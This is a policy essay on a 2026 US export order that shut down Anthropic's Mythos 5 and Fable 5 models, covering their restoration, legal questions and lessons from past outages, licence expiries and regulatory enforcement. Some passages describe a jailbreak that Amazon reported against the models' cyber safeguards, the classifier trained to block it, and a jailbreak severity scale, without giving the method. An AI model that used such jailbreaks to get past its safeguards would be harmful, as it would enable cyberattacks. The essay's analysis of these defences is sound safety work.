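The developers' output barely changed during the suspension. The share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable 5. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect may well have been zero. On average, each developer opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned.

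This is good evidence that suddenly losing a model can cause little disruption when a close substitute is ready, though it has limits, most of which Hua acknowledges. About 93 per cent of the group's pull requests were being merged before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample from the study, the developer who submitted a change had also merged it 95 per cent of the time. A developer who spent an extra hour correcting the weaker model's code would look just as productive. The developers had also used Fable 5 for only three days, far too little time to reorganise their work around it, and a model that a company had used for a year would be harder to replace.

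Mythos 5 users had a worse fallback because, according to Anthropic, no other model matched its ability to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. However, nobody seems to have measured the harm, for example by counting the vulnerabilities that defenders left unfixed in those weeks. There is also no public measurement of any attacks the shutdown prevented, so Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* goes too far in claiming that the shutdown certainly did not improve safety.

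Nobody has measured the effect on hospitals, banks or electricity grids either. The most detailed complaint came from Legion, an American company that makes tools for litigation lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". A company asking for an emergency injunction has to allege irreparable harm, so the claim is weak evidence of how much Legion lost.

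Anthropic could not restore service on its own, which was a problem however good the substitute was. *Sovereign by necessity* describes the order as a legally required withdrawal that the provider cannot fix. In an ordinary outage, the provider's engineers can work on the fault and estimate when service will resume. Here Anthropic could improve its safeguards, but only the government could decide when they were good enough.

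### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that talks had produced "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could have Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

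The government therefore restored the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, first. That was reasonable, because it knew who would be using the model and these organisations needed it most. They still had to wait two weeks. A list of essential users prepared in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, might have cut the wait to a few hours.

Foreign defenders waited longer for access to Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Frenkel and Swanson of the New York Times, but Anthropic wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, at home and abroad. The government apparently kept a say in who could use Mythos 5 even after it removed the legal requirement.

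Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The dispute ended with a restriction on one capability and a weaker model as the fallback. Anthropic already had classifiers that could block cybersecurity requests, so it might have been able to apply a cruder version of this restriction on the first night by sending anything related to security to Opus 4.8. That would have annoyed many programmers, but far fewer people than a worldwide shutdown. The form of the final settlement supports Rasser's (2026) argument, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*,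 that the government had no standard process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies.

Anthropic also made several commitments for the future:

- Government evaluators will get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the government.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
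- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Separately, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Sacks would presumably disagree, but if the scale had existed during the dispute, the two sides would at least have been arguing about the same question.

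It is unclear which of these changes persuaded the government. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the settlement, negotiated in private letters, produced no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, which Anthropic could do little to speed up. Lutnick's letters mention safeguards and cooperation. Another developer in the same position would not know whether to start by training a classifier or by negotiating.

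Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step toward objective standards for the whole government. That may prove true, but one privately negotiated return gives other companies very little to copy.

### Did politics play a part?

Anthropic and the administration were already in a bitter dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two days after the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day" showed he had been right to throw the company out, Fortune (2026) reported.

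Critics suspected that the government was using a security problem as leverage. Rozenshtein adds that it reportedly was not planning similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The suspicion also has some legal support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge ruled in August that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights with one form of the supply-chain designation. But an appeals court upheld a second form in September, and neither ruling concerned the export order.

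Other evidence suggests that the government was acting on a real security concern. The warning came from Amazon, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. The government also made a request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which suggests that its worries were not confined to one company. However, OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received a legal order after release. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern and warns against reading it as a deliberate kill switch against Europe.

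A real security concern and a grudge could both have influenced the decision, and the public evidence is not enough to distinguish their effects. Publishing the criteria would have let the government show that it applied the same test to everyone.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law normally applies when a controlled item, or the technical information behind it, reaches a foreigner. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and only text crosses the border. The order's legality therefore depended largely on whether providing access counts as an export.

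BIS had suggested for years that its rules do not cover remote use of software. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency took this position, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that under a 2016 rule, "potential access" to a technology is not enough to count as releasing it. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The remote-access bill mentioned earlier, then still before Congress, also suggests that existing rules did not cover remote use.

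Commerce has two plausible replies. First, foreign developers can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, so access may transfer some of the technology. Second, the regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein considers the second argument possible, but doubts that it could justify banning all foreign access unless the filters on dangerous answers failed.

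Lutnick's choice of legal provisions caused further problems. One covers military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreign person. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls. The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary customers, but the government's position is much stronger for foreign employees who handle the model's weights directly.

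No court has decided whether the order was lawful. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it because it exceeded the government's powers. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the restrictions. A shutdown of a few weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, and a customer who has the model back has little reason to continue the lawsuit.

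Kessler told Congress later that month that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that the government could take similar action again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

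## What does an outage cost where a service must keep running?

There are no measurements of how the June 2026 shutdown affected essential services, so the best evidence comes from outages with other causes, including expired certificates, faulty updates and ransomware. Most of these took away far more than an AI model, so they did more harm than a licence refusal would do today. But in both cases, a system people rely on stops working without warning.

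### When is "off" a safe state?

A machine's safe state is a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk. For most factory machines, that means switched off. If the sensor guarding an industrial press stops working, the controls cut the power. The factory loses some production, but the press can't injure anyone. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical industry's association, describes this as the normal response to a fault in factory automation. IEEE's *Failure state* gives the example of a railway signal that changes to stop when it fails. Engineers call such systems fail-safe.

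Shutting down an aircraft's flight controls at 10,000 metres because of a fault would create an emergency. Hitt and Mulcare (2001) therefore describe aircraft electronics that must detect a fault, isolate it and keep operating safely, which is called fail-operational design. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) quotes a strict definition, under which the system continues "with no change in objectives or performance" after any single failure. Meeting this definition usually requires spare components that are already running.

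Even in a factory, ZVEI rules out cutting the power where doing so would itself create a hazard, for example by making a clamp release a tool.

The 10,000-chip training cluster from earlier is like the press, since stopping it costs money but injures nobody. The hospital with 16 chips is more like the aircraft, because stopping them could harm patients unless radiologists can take over. If they can, the hospital keeps operating and the chips may stop safely. Whether a chip can safely fail closed therefore depends on what it is used for and whether people can take over its work.

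ZVEI also describes a middle course, "degraded operation", in which a machine with a known fault continues within strict limits. Its everyday example is a run-flat tyre, which lets a driver reach a garage at reduced speed. The control system must first check that the fault is tolerable, and ZVEI excludes machines that have only one safety channel, because nothing would protect people if that channel failed. A regulator could reasonably treat a lapsed licence the same way, letting the hospital continue for a limited time if other evidence, such as a recent inspection, still showed that its chips were in place.

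### The cost of stopping for no reason

A spurious trip occurs when a safety system shuts down a process although there is no danger. The equivalent in licensing is a false alarm that leads to a shutdown. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, explains that these trips are a safety problem as well as an expense, because operators lose trust in a system that keeps stopping them and may bypass it, and because every restart gives them another chance to make a mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, add that a sudden stop puts stress on equipment.

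Fail-safe design makes the problem worse. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) points out that a system that shuts down whenever a part fails or the power goes out will sometimes interrupt a process that was running normally. A chip that fails closed has the same weakness. A hospital whose chips had shut down three times through no fault of its own would probably look for chips that did not need a licence.

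Chemical plants often reduce spurious trips by installing three sensors and shutting down only if two of them detect danger. Ye gives the rate of spurious trips for this arrangement as

6(1 − β)²λ²t + βλ

Here λ is the rate at which one sensor gives false signals, t is the average time to repair it, and β is the share of false signals whose cause affects all the sensors at once. The first term covers independent faults. Any of the three sensors may fail, at a combined rate of 3λ. One of the other two must then fail before the first is repaired, and the probability of that is about 2λt. The second term covers faults with a common cause.

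Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and takes three days to repair. With a single sensor, false signals would stop the plant once a decade. With three sensors and no common causes, they would stop it about once in 2,000 years. If 5 per cent of false signals have a common cause, they would stop it once in 184 years, and common causes would account for more than 90 per cent of those stoppages.

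A licensing scheme could use the same method and stop a hospital's chips only if two of three checks failed: the licence renewal, the location query and an inspection record. The method would work less well than in the example, because the renewal and the location query would usually travel over the same network, so one severed cable would make both fail. An inspection record would be a much more independent check. Voting also lets a cheat pass by faking any two checks.

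### Two permissions that expired by mistake

On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries that used equipment from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson failed at the same time. In *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), Ericsson said its preliminary analysis had traced the failures to an expired certificate in two versions of its software. A certificate is a signed file that proves a machine or program is genuine, and like a digital licence, it is valid for a limited time.

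In Japan, SoftBank's 4G service was down nationwide for 4 hours and 25 minutes. SoftBank acknowledged in its *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) that customers' phones switched to the older 3G network, which struggled with the extra traffic. The Japan Times (2018) reported that people could not call for an ambulance or report a fire. In Britain, around 32 million subscribers lost service, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018) reported that the operator O2 expected its network to be fully working the next morning. The British outage therefore lasted roughly a day.

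SoftBank's network failed at 1.39 pm in Tokyo (4.39 am in London), and Engadget (2018) reported that O2's failed at about 5 am. The two companies shared only the software, which probably stopped working on both networks at the same moment. Ericsson told SoftBank that carriers in 11 countries had the same fault. The software had run without trouble for nine months, so an ordinary trial before installation would not have revealed the fault.

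SoftBank restored service by reinstalling an older version of the software. The owner of a licensed chip could not go back to an old licence in the same way, because in Petrie's design the chip rejects licences it has already used, so everyone would have to wait for the issuer to provide a new one.

The second case is even closer to a licence failure. VMware makes software that lets one server run many virtual machines. On 12 August 2008, customers who had installed a recent update could not start their virtual machines and saw an error message saying that the product had expired. According to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), its developers had left a time limit in the finished product by mistake. The company withdrew the update and aimed to release a patch by 6 pm the same day. It did not disclose how many customers were affected.

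In the meantime, customers could set their servers to an earlier date, though VMware warned that this might break databases and mail servers. One question on its list was whether it could quickly open a "licensing backdoor", and it replied that there wasn't one. Having no backdoor is right for security, but it left honest customers with no emergency override.

As Lowe (2008) understood it in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, virtual machines that were already running should have carried on, because the software checked for expiry only when somebody started or moved a machine. Petrie's chip, by contrast, halts mid-task. A digital licence that blocked only new jobs would disrupt a hospital less, since its scan-reading program might run for months without a restart. But such a licence would also let a training run continue until something interrupted it.

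### What AWS learned about mass renewal

The October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is the best available indication of how a large renewal system might fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two programs that were updating the same address records in northern Virginia. One was running late and overwrote a new record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record as out of date, leaving no address for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

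The fault began at 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers restored the address by 2.25 am. The wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours, until 2.20 pm, largely because of two other problems that would also threaten a licensing scheme.

First, AWS's management system keeps a short lease on every physical server and renews it after a check every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases ran out. Programs already running were unharmed, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When the database returned, so many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work, restarted some of the management machines, and had renewed every lease by 5.28 am, about three hours after the database returned. The renewals took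 slightly longer than the database fault itself had lasted.

A licence issuer that came back after a few days offline would face a similar rush. With stored licences, most chips would still be running, but their requests to refill their stores would compete with requests from chips that had stopped. The issuer should plan to give priority to hospitals whose chips have stopped, and rehearse doing it.

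The second problem was that a separate system tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, wrongly marked healthy ones as broken, and removed them from service. The servers alternated between passing and failing, which added to the testing system's workload and led to more removals. At 9.36 am, engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer (a program that shares traffic between servers) can remove because of failed checks.

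Regulators should copy that limit. If thousands of unconnected licence holders fail a check in the same hour, by far the most likely explanation is a broken check. The issuer could cap the number of chips that automatic refusals can stop in a day and require a person to approve any beyond that. The cap shouldn't apply to very large clusters, because a cheat might deliberately cause many other licence holders to fail so that its own failure doesn't stand out.

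AWS had designed its customer support site to skip a check on customers' accounts if the check gave no answer. During the outage the check gave wrong answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Designers who decide whether a chip fails open or closed usually think about a missing reply, but a mistaken refusal is just as possible, and failing open does not protect against it.

AWS published no figures on harm to its customers' own users. Its account is strong evidence of how such systems break and recover, but it provides no evidence of how an outage harms patients.

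### What happens to patients when hospitals lose their computers?

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Researchers later estimated the effect on American hospitals by repeatedly probing their internet-connected systems from outside. At least 759 hospitals, about a third of those studied, lost some digital service, and more than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients use or that directly support their care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

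This method can quickly check from outside whether services at many hospitals have stopped responding, but it can't show whether CrowdStrike's update was the cause or whether anybody was harmed. The outage resembled a licence shutdown in that one supplier's mistake reached all its customers within hours. It was harder to repair than a licence shutdown would be, because technicians often had to restart computers by hand, whereas an issuer could send new licence files over the network.

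Ransomware attacks provide much better evidence on deaths. The attackers encrypt a hospital's files and demand money for the key, so the hospital needs an outsider's permission to use its own computers. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks to hospitals' bills to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

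An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces*, describes the method in detail. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers chose comparison hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's local market, so that they would not be treating its diverted patients. The study focused on patients admitted before the attack, when neither the patients nor the hospital could have known it was coming. This rules out sicker patients choosing the hospital once its computers were down.

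The draft also indicates that the services that suffered most were outpatient imaging, where revenue fell by 44 per cent in the first week, and emergency care, where 26 per cent fewer patients arrived by ambulance. The average hospital lost about $1.5 million in revenue, or two-thirds of a per cent of its annual total. During a 2022 attack, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

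The headline figure makes the size of the effect on deaths look more certain than it is. The draft put the increase at 21 or 36 per cent, depending on the comparison group, or roughly 8 to 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and the lower estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The draft found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients may have died only weeks sooner than they otherwise would have. Even so, the increase was larger in attacks that forced a hospital to turn away ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the loss of computers was the cause.

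Some attacks have milder effects. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that when the ransomware hit England's National Health Service in 2017, infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day. The paper reported no increase in deaths, but it counted only deaths in emergency departments, which would miss most of the patients in the American study.

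Losing an AI model should do much less damage than any of these attacks. A hospital would keep its patient records, scanners and drug-dispensing machines, and lose only the software that helps doctors interpret the results, so the ransomware figures are best treated as an upper limit. The difference in damage will shrink if hospitals reorganise their work around AI, for example by employing fewer radiologists.

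### A legal cut-off at an oil refiner

Technical faults differ from a licence refusal in an important way: somebody is trying to fix them. Nayara Energy's case is more like the June 2026 order. Nayara, an Indian company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company. Nayara's employees lost access to official email and company data, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported.

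Nayara had paid for its software licences and argued that EU sanctions had no force under Indian law. It asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the service. Microsoft did so before the hearing on 30 July, so the judge let Nayara withdraw the case without deciding whether the suspension was lawful (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The lawsuit over Anthropic's models ended the same way a year later.

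Reports differ on whether Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara lasted two days or about eight. The longer figure comes from Reuters' sources, cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. During the suspension, Nayara turned to the Indian internet company Rediff for replacement email.

In court, Nayara alleged that the outage had caused severe disruption. After Microsoft restored the service, Nayara announced that there had been "no disruption to business continuity", as quoted in Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Neither statement is strong evidence, because Nayara had a reason to exaggerate its losses when suing for urgent relief and to play them down when reassuring its customers. The refinery did reduce its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a shortage of fuel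 storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts because of the sanctions.

The refinery probably came through well because Microsoft supplied its email and not the systems that control its furnaces and pipes. An energy company that ran its plant with a hosted AI model would not have that protection. Nayara's experience also suggests that a foreign legal order can affect an essential service through a supplier that has no wish to harm it, and that the customer may get no useful warning.

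### How far do essential services depend on AI?

Most American hospitals and British financial firms already use AI. The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) found that 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. These programs estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of British financial firms were using AI. The firms rated 62 per cent of their uses as low importance to the business and 16 per cent as high importance.

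Those numbers measure use, not dependence. A bank that loses the model it uses to draft letters can write them itself, but if it loses the model that blocks fraudulent payments, it has seconds to decide whether to let payments through unchecked. Many of the hospitals' predictive programs are small enough to run on ordinary computers, so a licence on advanced chips would not affect them. Figures for electricity grids and emergency services are much scarcer. Probably only a small part of the essential work in these sectors now depends on anything a chip or model licence could stop, but regulators should ask operators directly rather than rely on surveys of AI use.

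The more useful question for an operator is what would take over. Each of the usual fallbacks works against some shutdowns and not others.

| Fallback | Works when | Fails when | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Only the newest model is withdrawn | The provider or the customer's account is cut off | Test it on the service's own cases |
| Second supplier | One provider is affected | Both use the same data centre, or too many customers switch at once | Keep a working account and compatible software |
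| Model on the service's own computers | The provider or network is down | The chips' own digital licence has expired | Keep enough chips and update the model |
| Manual work | Staff have the time and skill | Too few staff are on duty, or they are out of practice | Hold regular drills |

The programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June had the first of these and coped well, but they had used the model for only three days, so they had not had time to lose any skills.

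A study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors may perform worse without AI once they are used to working with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible polyps. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

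The study was observational, and something else may have changed in those months, such as the number of patients each doctor had to see. Its 1,443 examinations without AI were enough to detect a fall but not to measure it precisely, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 to over 10 percentage points. The result is still worrying for anyone who treats manual work as a reliable fallback because, if it is right, a hospital that loses its AI provides worse care than it did before adopting it.

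Occasional drills without AI may be too little to preserve doctors' skills. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others, so the doctors kept practising without it, but their detection rate still fell. Drills would still reveal missing phone numbers, expired passwords and understaffed shifts. A hospital should measure how well its staff perform during each drill, because it can't otherwise know whether the fallback is getting worse.

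Skilled staff may still be too slow to replace the software. If the hospital receives ten scans an hour and a radiologist can read four, it needs three radiologists to keep up. If it has saved money by keeping only one on the night shift, that radiologist can read 40 per cent of the scans.

### Why failing together costs more

In the ransomware research, when one hospital lost its computers, neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients it could not treat. McGlave and colleagues, in a draft paper, found no increase in deaths at those neighbours. This is reassuring about isolated failures, but they are a poor guide to a shutdown that affects every hospital at once, because patients would have no unaffected hospital nearby.

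Suppose a region has ten hospitals. Each receives 100 emergency patients a day and could treat 110. A hospital that loses its systems can treat only 80, so the other 20 patients have to go elsewhere. This drop is within the range that Neprash and colleagues measured.

| Hospitals failing at once | Patients needing another hospital each day | Spare places in the others | Patients with nowhere to go |
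|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

If the ten hospitals failed for a day each, one after another, every patient would find a place, but if all ten failed on the same day, 200 patients would be left without one. Simultaneous failures add patients to the queue and remove the places that would have taken them.

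Real hospitals come under strain before they run out of room. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments next to a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Patients waited longer, and more of them left without seeing a doctor.

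Patients who cannot wait for treatment are most at risk. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were treated at hospitals near one under cyberattack. The share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. However, 4.5 per cent could mean as few as one survivor among 22 patients, so the true effect may be considerably smaller. The drop is compatible with the finding of no extra deaths among patients at neighbouring hospitals overall, since cardiac arrests are a small fraction of admissions.

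When many customers lose service at once, they can also overload the backups. SoftBank's 3G network could have carried a few thousand stranded customers, but not all of them. If a leading AI model went offline, its users would move to the same two or three competitors within minutes, and those companies would have to limit everyone's requests unless they had agreed in advance to serve hospitals and emergency services first.

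The way licences expire determines how many users lose service at once. Ericsson's certificate expired everywhere at the same moment. Petrie's chips count clock cycles, so their licences would run out at different times. If a million chips each held a single 6.8-day licence and the issuer went offline, about 15 per cent would stop each day. The hospital with 16 chips would lose one roughly every ten hours, which would give its staff time to notice and call for help. After a power cut, however, all 16 chips would start new licences together and so could all stop together. The issuer should therefore give the chips in one hospital allowances of different lengths.

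A provider that has to withdraw a hosted model can also stagger the withdrawal, disconnecting essential services last and region by region. Anthropic had no time to do this in June 2026.

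## How do other licensing regimes respond to a breach?

Governments have little experience of enforcing AI licences, but they have dealt for decades with factories, banks and energy companies that break their licence conditions or can no longer meet them. Similarly, web browser designers have to decide what happens when a browser checks the certificate that proves a website is genuine and gets no response.

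### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that a regulator should start gently and get tougher only with companies that refuse to cooperate. Their example of an "enforcement pyramid", which could suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six steps:

1. The regulator tries to persuade the company to comply.
2. It sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil fine.
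4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It shuts the plant or suspends the licence.
6. It revokes the licence permanently.

The regulator moves up the pyramid when the company resists and back down when it complies, which game theorists call tit for tat. Persuasion is at the bottom, the widest part, because most cases should end there.

The case for starting with persuasion comes largely from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some managers obeyed costly rules even where nobody would have prosecuted them, because they thought it was right or because it was the law. Others complied only when it was profitable. Threats insult the first group and make them resist, but if inspectors rely on trust alone, the second group is likely to cheat. Persuasion also takes less of inspectors' time, since mine inspectors who prosecute every breach spend more time in court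 than in mines.

Mild steps such as warnings work because severe ones can follow. A company that expects a warning letter to lead only to another letter can save money by stalling, but not if a fine and then a suspension will follow. Regulators also need penalties between the two extremes, because a regulator that can only withdraw licences may rarely be able to use that power. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air. This is so drastic that it is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, and the station therefore has little reason to fear it.

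The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 had the effect of switching off a widely used AI model, which seems just as drastic. The administration says officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. If so, their enforcement pyramid had nothing between persuasion and a worldwide shutdown.

Ayres and Braithwaite would see some value in the demonstration, since they think one well-publicised use of a severe sanction can make other companies take an agency's warnings seriously. But they want the agency to give plenty of warning and enough time to comply. They add that an agency that rarely uses its great powers risks losing in court the first time it tries. The lawsuit over the Anthropic order ended without a ruling, so companies still don't know whether the power would survive a challenge.

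Pyramids are popular, but the evidence that they work is limited. A study of 96 Australian agencies, which Ayres and Braithwaite cite, identified a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, but it could not measure whether those agencies achieved better results. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations, and found little sign that the agency practised tit for tat. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that companies behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A version that drew on restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing harm, improved attitudes but not behaviour.

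Nielsen and Parker's results are better evidence that tit for tat is hard to carry out than that it fails, because a survey has few cases from which to measure the method's effect if officials seldom use it. *Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* describes a more favourable test, a quasi-experiment in which officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax and withheld harsher penalties from those that cooperated.

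Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, warns that giving officials so much discretion risks inconsistency and favouritism unless they get guidance or training. This is a particular risk with AI, where a regulator may oversee only a few large developers and has already treated two of them differently.

A pyramid of escalating sanctions suits a company that expects to deal with the regulator for years, such as Nvidia or a large cloud provider. It is of little use against a shell company that buys one shipment of chips and then disappears, because its owners can return under another name and start again at the mildest sanction.

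### Automatic restrictions on weak banks

A regulator may also be unwilling to escalate. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed bank regulators for acting too late, and in 1991 Congress removed some of their discretion. Under the resulting system, called prompt corrective action, regulators must impose restrictions on a bank when its capital falls below set levels. Capital, roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits.

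The table gives the main thresholds and consequences in the U.S. Code and the regulators' rules. It uses capital as a share of total assets, the simplest of several measures. A bank that falls short on any one measure can drop into a lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
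| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The same, with limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and needs approval to grow or open branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must do more, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | The regulator must generally put the bank under outside control within 90 days |

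The regulator can take a different action at the 90-day deadline if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. It must justify the exception again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the quarter that starts 270 days after it first fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver to take it over, unless the bank meets several tests of recovery and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

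The financial crisis was the first serious test of prompt corrective action, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, found disappointing results. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without first crossing a threshold. After accounting for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through the process, a difference that could be due to chance.

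This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that raised capital to stay above the thresholds. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for this reason. They also said that the deadline gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. There is little evidence that the system reduced the cost of each failure, and its effect on the number of failures is largely unknown.

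Much of the trouble came from using capital as the trigger, since capital falls late, after loans have gone bad and earnings have dropped. Regulators had put more than 80 per cent of the failed banks GAO reviewed on a watch list, a median of 631 days before they failed. But the regulators often took no enforcement action, or waited until the final days before a bank failed or crossed a threshold.

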